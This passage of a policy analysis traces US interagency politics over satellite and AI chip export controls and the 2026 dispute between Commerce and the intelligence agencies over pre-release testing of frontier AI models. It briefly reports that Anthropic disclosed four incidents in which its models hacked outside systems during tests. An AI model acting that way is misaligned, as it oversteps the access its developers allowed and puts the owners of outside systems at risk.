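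This fits poorly with the rule that officials defend their agency's authority, because State recommended giving up some of its own. Two things may explain it. President Obama was reforming export controls generally and wanted the change. Defense also buys from the same companies, so it had reason to care whether they survived. Support from the department that had gained a veto in 1999 removed the main argument of the committees that had blocked Berman. Buck McKeon, the Republican chairman of Armed Services, was one of four House members whom the Satellite Industry Association thanked for leading the reform.

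Obama signed the repeal on 2 January 2013 as section 1261 of another defence act, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The White House had pointed out that satellites were the only items on the Munitions List that the President could not move himself. The act let him move them, provided that he consulted the agencies, certified that each change served national security and notified Congress. State and Commerce proposed rules that May and issued them a year later, and most commercial satellites went back to Commerce in November 2014. This was nearly 16 years after the transfer to State, which had happened less than a year after the first newspaper reports.

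SpaceNews reported that the 2013 act kept one part of the old policy, an effective ban on exporting satellites and their parts to China. The ban addressed the worry about Chinese rockets that had started the affair, and it outlasted the dispute over which department should license exports to other countries.

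## AI chips: how White House overrides and a short-staffed bureau shaped the rules

AI chips have stayed on Commerce's list since the government first restricted them in 2022, so a change in legal authority cannot explain why policy on them has changed direction several times.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped exports of the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines to China. BIS issued the rules and would presume that licence applications should be denied. The rules also covered goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan could not supply them instead.

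White House staff designed the AI chip rules. The magazine The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the idea to a Georgetown University think tank and a commission on AI that Congress created. Several researchers from the two groups joined the White House in 2021 and turned their proposals into a plan. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, then got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to support it.

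Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but his officials wanted Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to adopt similar ones, and the talks were slow. In August China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. That month Commerce privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The news came out on 1 September, which gave five weeks' warning to anyone who took it as a sign of a wider rule. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, it caused confusion until the full rules appeared.

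Bargaining between agencies had little to do with the decision to act. The President wanted controls, and his staff knew more about chips than the departments did. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, might have spoken for exporters, but he was a former career defence official (interviewed in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*). He defended going ahead without the allies. By the test Halperin proposed for Gates, Estevez apparently kept much of his old department's outlook, which supports Krasner's point about the President's power to choose the players.

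### The chip that Commerce wanted to allow

The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

Officials spent months in 2023 arguing about where to put a new limit. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. One of The Wire China's sources said the other three departments and the White House rejected this. The rule BIS issued in October 2023 banned both chips.

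Agency conflict explains this decision better than it explains any other in the history of the chip controls, although the account of who opposed whom comes from a single anonymous source. All the departments wanted to keep China behind, but they disagreed about how strict the limit should be. The Commerce Department, which is responsible for exports, wanted the looser limit and lost.

Raimondo did more than speak for Nvidia, however. She supported other parts of the rule, including one that extended the controls to foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China, and she pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to match American limits. One would expect that pressure from a Commerce Secretary, who would not want foreign firms to take a market that American firms had to give up.

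### The Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials next worried about chips reaching China through other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* calls the administration's most ambitious attempt to shape the future of AI. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, countries under an arms embargo could buy none, and most others faced national caps, by default about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027.

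Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, described the trade-off behind it. The more American chips there are abroad, the more will end up in China, but strict limits leave a gap in the market that Chinese companies might fill. Most later disputes have been about which risk is larger.

Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. China's share of its revenue had fallen from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, so a worldwide rule threatened more of its future sales than another rule on China alone would have. In May 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the rule "must go". Five days later BIS announced that it was rescinding it, two days before most companies had to comply.

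This reversal is evidence for neither theory because a new president had taken office, but what followed is more useful. BIS said it would replace the rule but had no worldwide replacement eighteen months later. The administration instead negotiated with buyers case by case, for example in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nazak Nikakhtar, who had run BIS for part of Trump's first term, praised these confidential terms, which she thought were stricter than the caps.

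### The H20, the H200 and the President's share

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its computing power below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which amounted to a ban. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

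Neither the H20 nor China's army had changed in those months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made his case to the President in person. Trump called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that he sounded like Nvidia in private. The administration was also negotiating with China over rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In May it restricted chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. BIS staff did not help draft the software control.

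A reversal with no change in the threat should be one sign of bargaining between agencies. Here, however, the President bargained with a company and a foreign government, and no department's victory explains the result. A planner who valued rare earths more than a few years' lead in AI might have made the same trade. The goal had changed from the one Biden's officials gave, but the government could still have been pursuing a single goal.

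In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power by BIS's measure. A January 2026 BIS rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of about that class. Sellers had to certify that American customers would not face shortages, ship China at most half as much computing power as they sold at home, and have the chips tested in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore entered the United States before going to China, which let the government collect its 25 per cent share as an import tariff.

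The strategic case for this rule is that Nvidia's newest chips were by then far better than the H200, so the United States would stay about a generation ahead. But Biden's National Security Adviser, Jake Sullivan, had rejected that approach in September 2022, saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. The government returned to something like the older strategy because a different President preferred it.

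### A draft that lasted fifteen days

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a 129-page draft to replace the Diffusion Rule. The draft would have required foreign buyers of AI chips to have American licences. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, this was the sixth version, and a draft cannot leave Commerce without Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. The other agencies had two weeks to comment.

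On 5 March, before the two weeks were over, a White House official told the outlet that the draft did "not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". A second official called it a very early set of ideas, although it was the sixth version. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March.

In 2023 the White House had rejected a Commerce proposal for being too loose, and now it rejected one for being too strict. A forecaster who assumed that Commerce wants sales would have been right only in 2023. Commerce may instead want to decide who gets chips, since worldwide licensing would have given Lutnick a say over every large purchase. But that explanation comes after the event, and one more case could easily contradict it. Axios reported that Trump himself wanted to control how much access each country received, so that he could use it in negotiations. On that account, the President and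 his Commerce Secretary wanted the same power, and the President did not want a published rule to limit him.

Another part of Commerce, the International Trade Administration (ITA), had the job of selling American AI abroad. It runs the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025 to assemble chips, models and software into packages for friendly countries. Companies chosen for the programme get faster licence reviews, priority for federal credit, and help from American diplomats. But BIS issues the licences, so ITA was promising quick approvals that BIS had to deliver, while BIS was drafting rules that would have required more approvals.

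The conflict became public in June 2026, when a letter from Commerce led Anthropic to withdraw a new model two weeks before applications to the AI export programme closed. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers. The White House described its approach as a balance between innovation and security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the letter might be a one-off and that the benefits of joining the programme remained.

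### How a slow bureau makes policy

Trump wanted to sell more American chips abroad, but the bureau that approves the sales became slower in 2025. The main account is Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (10 April 2026), which TTNews reprinted as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. More than twenty people anonymously described the bureau to Bloomberg Law's reporters.

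| | Before | 2025 or early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS staff | About 530 in 2024 | 101 fewer, a fall of 19 per cent |
| Rulemaking and licensing staff | 218 in the 2025 budget request | Nearly a fifth had left |
| Average wait for a licence | 38 days in fiscal 2023 | 76 days for chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 |
| Licences processed | Nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 | About 25 per cent fewer in 2025 than the year before |

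The waiting time may not have doubled. The 76 days come from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that was lobbying for faster approvals, and cover chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan. The 38 days appear to be BIS's average for all applications. Someone familiar with the bureau's work also pointed out that chips going to allied countries need a licence only in special cases, such as possible use in missiles, and those cases may always have been slow.

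The fall in licences has several causes. The same person said that applications fell by 15 per cent and that the government had shut down for 43 days. If applications fell by 15 per cent and BIS processed 25 per cent fewer, the number processed per application received fell by about 12 per cent. The shutdown lasted nearly 12 per cent of a year, so it could account for most of that drop, depending on how much licensing continued during it. Staff losses clearly hurt the bureau, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

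The evidence about procedure is stronger. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine, and previous heads rarely looked at individual applications. Kessler reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly all of them. Spending two minutes on each would take him more than three hours a day. When companies complained, he reportedly told them to call him. Several people said Lutnick often wanted the final word as well, though the person familiar with the bureau denied this. Only two of the twelve most senior posts in the licensing branch were still held by the same person as at the start of 2025.

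A company that gets no reply from BIS has to wait, unlike encryption exporters under the 2000 rule. When BIS is slow to issue licences, exports fall, but when it is slow to write a rule or blacklist a company, sales it might have stopped go ahead. A staff shortage can therefore make policy stricter towards Japan and looser towards a suspected smuggler in the same month, without any official choosing either result.

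Some of the slowness was deliberate. BIS stopped processing licences for a time early in 2025, and a White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over. But the administration did not say it wanted allies to wait longer for chips, and its export programme promised the opposite. The delay for allies fits Allison's organisational process model. It has little to do with rivalry between agencies, so a forecaster who looked only for rivalry would miss it.

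### The Chinese subsidiaries

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that any company with a parent headquartered in China needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips, wherever the buyer is located. The Commerce Department under Raimondo had extended the controls to these companies in 2023. The Diffusion Rule included a similar requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, it did not explain which requirements were still in force.

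FDD, a think tank that favours tighter controls, concludes in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms may have sold large numbers of chips through this gap. Its best evidence is that the guidance let buyers keep using chips they had obtained without a licence. BIS would have had little need to mention such chips if there were none. Its other evidence, a surge of orders from Southeast Asia, is weaker because the region was also building data centres for other customers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap.

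No agency had asked for this gap. Sacks, who wanted the Diffusion Rule gone, had also called for aggressive steps against diversion to China. The gap most likely arose because officials cancelled a long rule in a hurry and the bureau that should have closed it was losing the staff who could do so.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. State, Defense, the Treasury and the US Trade Representative wanted it on the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November 2026 that they had wanted this for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent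 blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Under the regulations, other departments could have outvoted Commerce on this, because a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies to the list by majority vote. Bessent's side had three of the five votes if the Treasury took part; otherwise State and Defense also needed Energy's vote. Either no one forced a vote or Commerce did not publish the result. In both cases, Commerce's role in chairing the committee and writing the notice mattered more than the number of votes against it. Commerce had added no company for more than a year, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

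Reportedly, White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and Kessler had told other deputies that the decision belonged to the Secretary. On 5 November, Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why the company was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Commerce denies that this conversation took place. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it also said that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, that its agents had inspected the company's sites, and that Justice had taken over the criminal case.

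Huang then admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China, and he resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. BIS announced its rule on remote access three days later. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, the same day Nvidia reinstated Huang (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Commerce acted 18 days after the reported confrontation, following about a year of pressure that had produced no result.

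According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese and other embargoed customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, a small number for a commercial data centre. Operators already above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

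*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls this the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule is 132 pages long and was announced only a week after Huang's admission became public, so much of the text must have existed already. The scandal explains why the rule came out in mid-November, and probably why the Treasury and the National Security Council could take the drafting away from Commerce. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security disowned the rule while issuing it, which agencies rarely do.

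Even so, Commerce kept part of its power. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had to determine which countries posed a higher risk of diversion. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards.

Neither secretary behaved quite as his post would predict. Bessent had led the trade talks with China, which should have made him the more cautious of the two. Lutnick was in charge of the controls but reportedly feared that enforcing them would restart the trade war. The two men had both wanted the Treasury job in 2024 and had since quarrelled over trade policy. Allison would have called this history part of the "baggage" that officials bring to their posts. A forecaster could have learned of it from newspapers but not from an organisation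 chart.

### The case for one strategy, or one President

The best argument against the agency-conflict view is that the main policy has barely changed. Trump's first administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and extended the controls to foreign-made chips in 2020. Biden's officials built on the same legal tools. Trump's second administration made it harder to ship chipmaking equipment to factories in China, and its AI plan recommended new limits on parts for that equipment. Morrison Foerster describes steady expansion since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". No president has let China buy Nvidia's best chips. This is the kind of agreement at the top that Robert Art described.

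Some policies that seem contradictory are also consistent with a plan. In August 2025 the administration let China buy H20s but made it harder for foreign chipmakers to equip their factories in China. Both moves would serve a strategy of keeping China buying American chips, because selling the chips gives China less reason to develop its own, and limiting the equipment makes developing them harder.

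The abrupt policy changes came mostly from the President and from trade negotiations. Trump made the H20 and H200 decisions himself. The US shelved the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, which Kessler had championed, under the truce that Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping reached in October 2025. Beijing had cited the rule as a reason for restricting rare earths. Career staff had reportedly warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to carry out, though the person familiar with the bureau disputed this.

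Trump had also removed many of the officials who would otherwise have argued with him. In April 2025 he dismissed the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and he later closed the directorate that had built Biden's controls. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology in July. With fewer officials and offices involved, there was less bargaining, and a company's chief executive could settle a question directly with the President. These dismissals and closures closely fit Krasner's point.

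| Decision | Who settled it | Does agency conflict explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Biden and his staff | No |
| Ban on the A800, 2023 | Three departments and the White House, against Commerce | Yes, the terms |
| End of the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | A new President | No |
| H20 ban and reversal, 2025 | Trump, during trade talks | No |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Trump | No |
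| Withdrawal of the draft, March 2026 | The White House, against Commerce | Partly |
| Slow licences, 2025 | Nobody, or Kessler | No |
| Gap over Chinese subsidiaries, 2025–26 | Nobody | No |
| Delay in blacklisting Megaspeed | Commerce, against three departments | Yes, unless Trump wanted it |
| November 2026 rule | The Treasury and the National Security Council, against Commerce | Yes, after a scandal |

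Agency conflict clearly explains one of the ten decisions, and probably two or three more. The delay over Megaspeed is the doubtful case. Bessent said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100. But the January rule allowed the H200, which is better, so either Bessent misspoke or Trump's wishes were less clear than Bessent claimed. On 16 November Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been avoiding a "blow up" with China, and said that he understood "both sides of it" (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). If Lutnick was protecting Trump's truce, Commerce was carrying out the President's policy and the other departments were resisting it. Since Trump told reporters he understood both sides, he had probably not given either a clear order, and agencies have the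 most room to fight when they lack one.

The feared escalation had not come by late November. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, and was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules. Enforcement depends largely on BIS. Operators of data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and their applications go to the licensing office that lost nearly a fifth of its staff.

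## Who tests new AI models: Commerce against the intelligence agencies in 2026

BIS can tell whether its rules cover a chip by reading the manufacturer's specifications, but even an AI model's developer learns what the model can do only by trying it on hard tasks. To justify restricting a model, a department therefore needs results from the office that tests it. Kessler told Congress that for Anthropic's models, that office was CAISI.

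Testers also choose what to look for and who sees the results. Codebreakers will probably test hacking ability first, and may learn little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If the results are secret, companies and members of Congress cannot easily dispute them. What testers learn also gives them bargaining power with the President, which helps explain why offices fought for a job with no power to ban anything.

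### The three camps of May 2026

The fight followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held it back from full public release. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* puts the number of previously unknown flaws it found at more than 10,000, and describes three camps inside the government:

- Commerce officials wanted CAISI to go on testing models under voluntary agreements. They argued that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon.
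- National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that Congress created to coordinate cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies.
- Pro-industry aides argued that any regulation could slow American companies and cost them their lead over China.

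Commerce's argument about trust is plausible, but Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against it. The NSA was already testing Mythos in May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), although Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. The security officials' argument was good on hacking but weaker on other risks. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, points out that companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. The aides were right that review has a drawback, since a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede this but think the danger of AI hacking justifies the delay.

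Most of what outsiders know about the camps comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, made the dispute famous. It relied on people who would not give their names because the proposal was still private. One of them called the dispute a "knife fight", and other outlets repeated the phrase. Officials who describe a turf fight to reporters are often taking part in it, so their accounts are better evidence that a dispute exists than of who was being unreasonable. The camps were also less united than the list suggests. In early June Reuters reported that the spy agencies were fighting one another over turf, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*.

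### An announcement that lasted three days

Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) quotes him as saying then that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". In April 2026 CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall replaced him. Krasner's point that the President chooses the players therefore applied to the testing office before the fight over testing became public.

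On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reads partly as a claim that Commerce should lead this testing. It described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, at Lutnick's direction, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards. The announcement also said that CAISI could test in classified settings and that experts from across the government could take part through a task force CAISI convened. Under these terms the intelligence agencies would have taken part in tests run by Commerce.

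That same week the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, pitched his plan for a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. On Friday 8 May CAISI took its announcement off the web. The Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, and The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were not told why. Commerce was still managing the testing in October.

A government with a settled plan would presumably have decided who spoke to the companies before one of its offices published an answer. But the contradiction lasted only three days, and a careless press office could have caused it. Cairncross's competing proposal is stronger evidence of rivalry, because he proposed to build elsewhere what Commerce already had. Even some allies of the intelligence agencies did not want that. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on 12 May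 that it would be "insane" for the NSA to lack early access, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too.

### The signing that Trump called off

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an official who said that David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, had called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing.

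Other accounts differ. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites reports that Sacks had spoken to Trump the evening before, and that several chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, but OpenAI reportedly supported it (Politico, cited in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

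By then officials had finished a text that divided the work among several agencies. A former adviser and some company heads stopped it by going directly to the President, much as Nvidia's chief executive had done over the H20 chip. The agencies' positions would not have predicted the cancellation, but they are better at predicting what Trump signed twelve days later.

### What changed between the draft and the order

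Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Readers can compare it clause by clause with the leaked May draft.

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the classified tests and the voluntary scheme | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The same |
| Who decides that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others in Defense | The same |
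| Commerce's part | The director of NIST is consulted | The Secretary of Commerce is consulted, through the director of NIST |
| Government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who runs a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | The same |
| Compulsory licensing | The section does not authorise it | The same |

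The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of Homeland Security. A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a government-set threshold. The remaining differences are editorial, such as "U.S. Government" becoming "Federal Government".

The pro-industry side won on the review period, which was cut from 90 days in the draft to 30. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had asked for 14 days, so they got 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. That looks like a resultant, but a single planner worried about staffing might have made the same cut. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent stretch in which companies released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would have about six models under review at any time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

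The change to Commerce's line, which added Secretary Lutnick to the consultation, is harder to interpret. It would fit with Commerce defending its place, but a lawyer could also have made the change for consistency, without any lobbying. The draft already named the other departments' secretaries, as in "the Secretary of War, through the Director of NSA" (the administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War) and "the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Director of CISA". The change gave Commerce no new power, and the order still leaves Commerce off the list of those the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered.

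What stayed the same between the two texts is better evidence about the agencies. Neither text contains the evaluation centre that Cairncross wanted or mentions CAISI or the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA got the most important decision, and the Treasury, which was not one of the three camps, was named first among the lead agencies. Frazier and Rozenshtein could see no clear reason for the Treasury to run a clearinghouse for software flaws, except perhaps Scott Bessent's influence. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent had warned Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, about the danger Mythos posed to the financial sector, and had won her over. A forecaster who knew only the agencies' formal duties would have expected CISA to lead. But CISA had lost a third of its staff, as the Brennan Center notes, and had little power to insist on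 the role.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks "won the battle" of delaying the order but "lost the war". This seems right about the order's text, because although the President could stop the order with a day's notice, he later signed nearly what his officials had written.

The leaked draft also shows that the early reports were unreliable. The Next Web reported that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported a day before the planned signing that the National Cyber Director's office would have 60 days to write the framework. The leaked draft does neither, and gives the job of writing the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The reports may have been based on other drafts, or each source may have described the order that would have suited their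 own office.

Sacks's fear that voluntary review would become compulsory was partly justified, though not because of this order. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section on model testing, and a later clause preserves the departments' existing legal powers. Commerce used one of those powers that month in its letter to Anthropic.

### Commerce loses its publications and keeps the work

In the week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross as one of those officials. Companies would still submit models, but the results would mostly stay inside the government. The Journal's sources were anonymous, as with the reporting on the camps.

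Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, complained about this to Cairncross and the President's science adviser in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) of 26 June. He argued that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when the government shares its assessments with developers, but the wording is ambiguous. The order tells agencies to set a threshold and to share assessments "as appropriate", then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, and that phrase may refer only to the threshold.

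Commerce remained active in testing over the summer, which suggests that the order had not settled the matter. Commerce's NIST launched a platform for grading models on 27 July, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The agencies' 60 days to design the voluntary scheme ended on Saturday 1 August, and on Monday 3 August the White House announced that the scheme was final. It did not publish the document or the metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the document still unpublished on 10 September. Meeting the deadline is some evidence that infighting had not paralysed the government, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies agreed or postponed the hard questions.

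In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as taking a key role in the new programme. But in October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce was managing the reviews, and that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been through them.

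In 2026 the security agencies gained formal authority over testing, but Commerce kept much of the work. The most likely explanation is the one Allison gave for the blockade of Cuba, that leaders use what an organisation has ready. CAISI had signed agreements, trained evaluators and dozens of completed tests. The roles were reversed in the 1990s, when Commerce gained formal authority over encryption but the security agencies kept much of the power. Because Commerce still ran the tests, it is unknown whether companies would walk away from tests run by intelligence agencies, as Commerce had warned.

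Commerce and the intelligence agencies may also be starting to divide the work. In late October Commerce's centre, by then called CAISSI, was involved in a benchmark that Scale AI built for the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The order's threshold covers only hacking, so Commerce could expand into chemistry without the NSA's consent.

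### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House issued another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order changes no regulations. The accord covers six frontier developers, and under the plan the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

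In early October Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry this out. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no authority from Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can recommend a restriction, but imposing one would require one of the usual routes.

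None of the task force's four leaders comes from Commerce, which manages the reviews. The June order left out the Director of National Intelligence, but four months later the director was in charge of the whole subject. In between, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models hacked outside systems during tests. This growing threat could explain why Trump wanted a task force, but not why he chose the director to lead it. Clayton, the new director, had his confirmation hearing only in July, so the promotion may reflect Trump's confidence in him rather than a victory for the intelligence agencies.

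The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027. Its first decision was to commission a report from the President's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The council, which will describe the risks, includes Sacks, a leading opponent of the May draft who joined after leaving the White House. The force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

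No agency represented ordinary users in the encryption debate. They have no seat on the force either, but Trump said it would also hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump put Clayton in charge to bring scattered work together, but other departments have kept adding to it. On 6 November the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The department may have been staking a claim, or it may have been following the June order, which told the Attorney General to prioritize crimes committed with AI. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and by late November the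 office's website named only two of its officials. That makes it harder to forecast from officials' positions, because outsiders first have to find out who holds them.

### Do officials' positions follow their posts?

Officials' jobs were a good predictor of who would want control of the tests. Commerce officials wanted the tests at Commerce, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to every model, and Cairncross proposed a centre that his own office had designed. The clearest case is Lutnick, who complained in 2025 about regulation in the name of national security, but whose department was claiming the lead role in national security testing by May 2026. He may not have changed his mind, because CAISI's agreements were voluntary and he could see them as a service to industry.

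An official's post was much less useful for predicting how much oversight they would want. Sacks kept opposing the order after he left his White House job, so his view did not depend on the post. Kupor's job, managing federal employees, implies no position on AI, but he is a Silicon Valley veteran and told Curi that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete. At the Defense Department, Michael is wary of rules that might slow developers, while the NSA wants to see every model before release. Both positions make sense for a department that buys AI and also has to defend against it, so an analyst who assigned Defense a single position would have been wrong about one of them.

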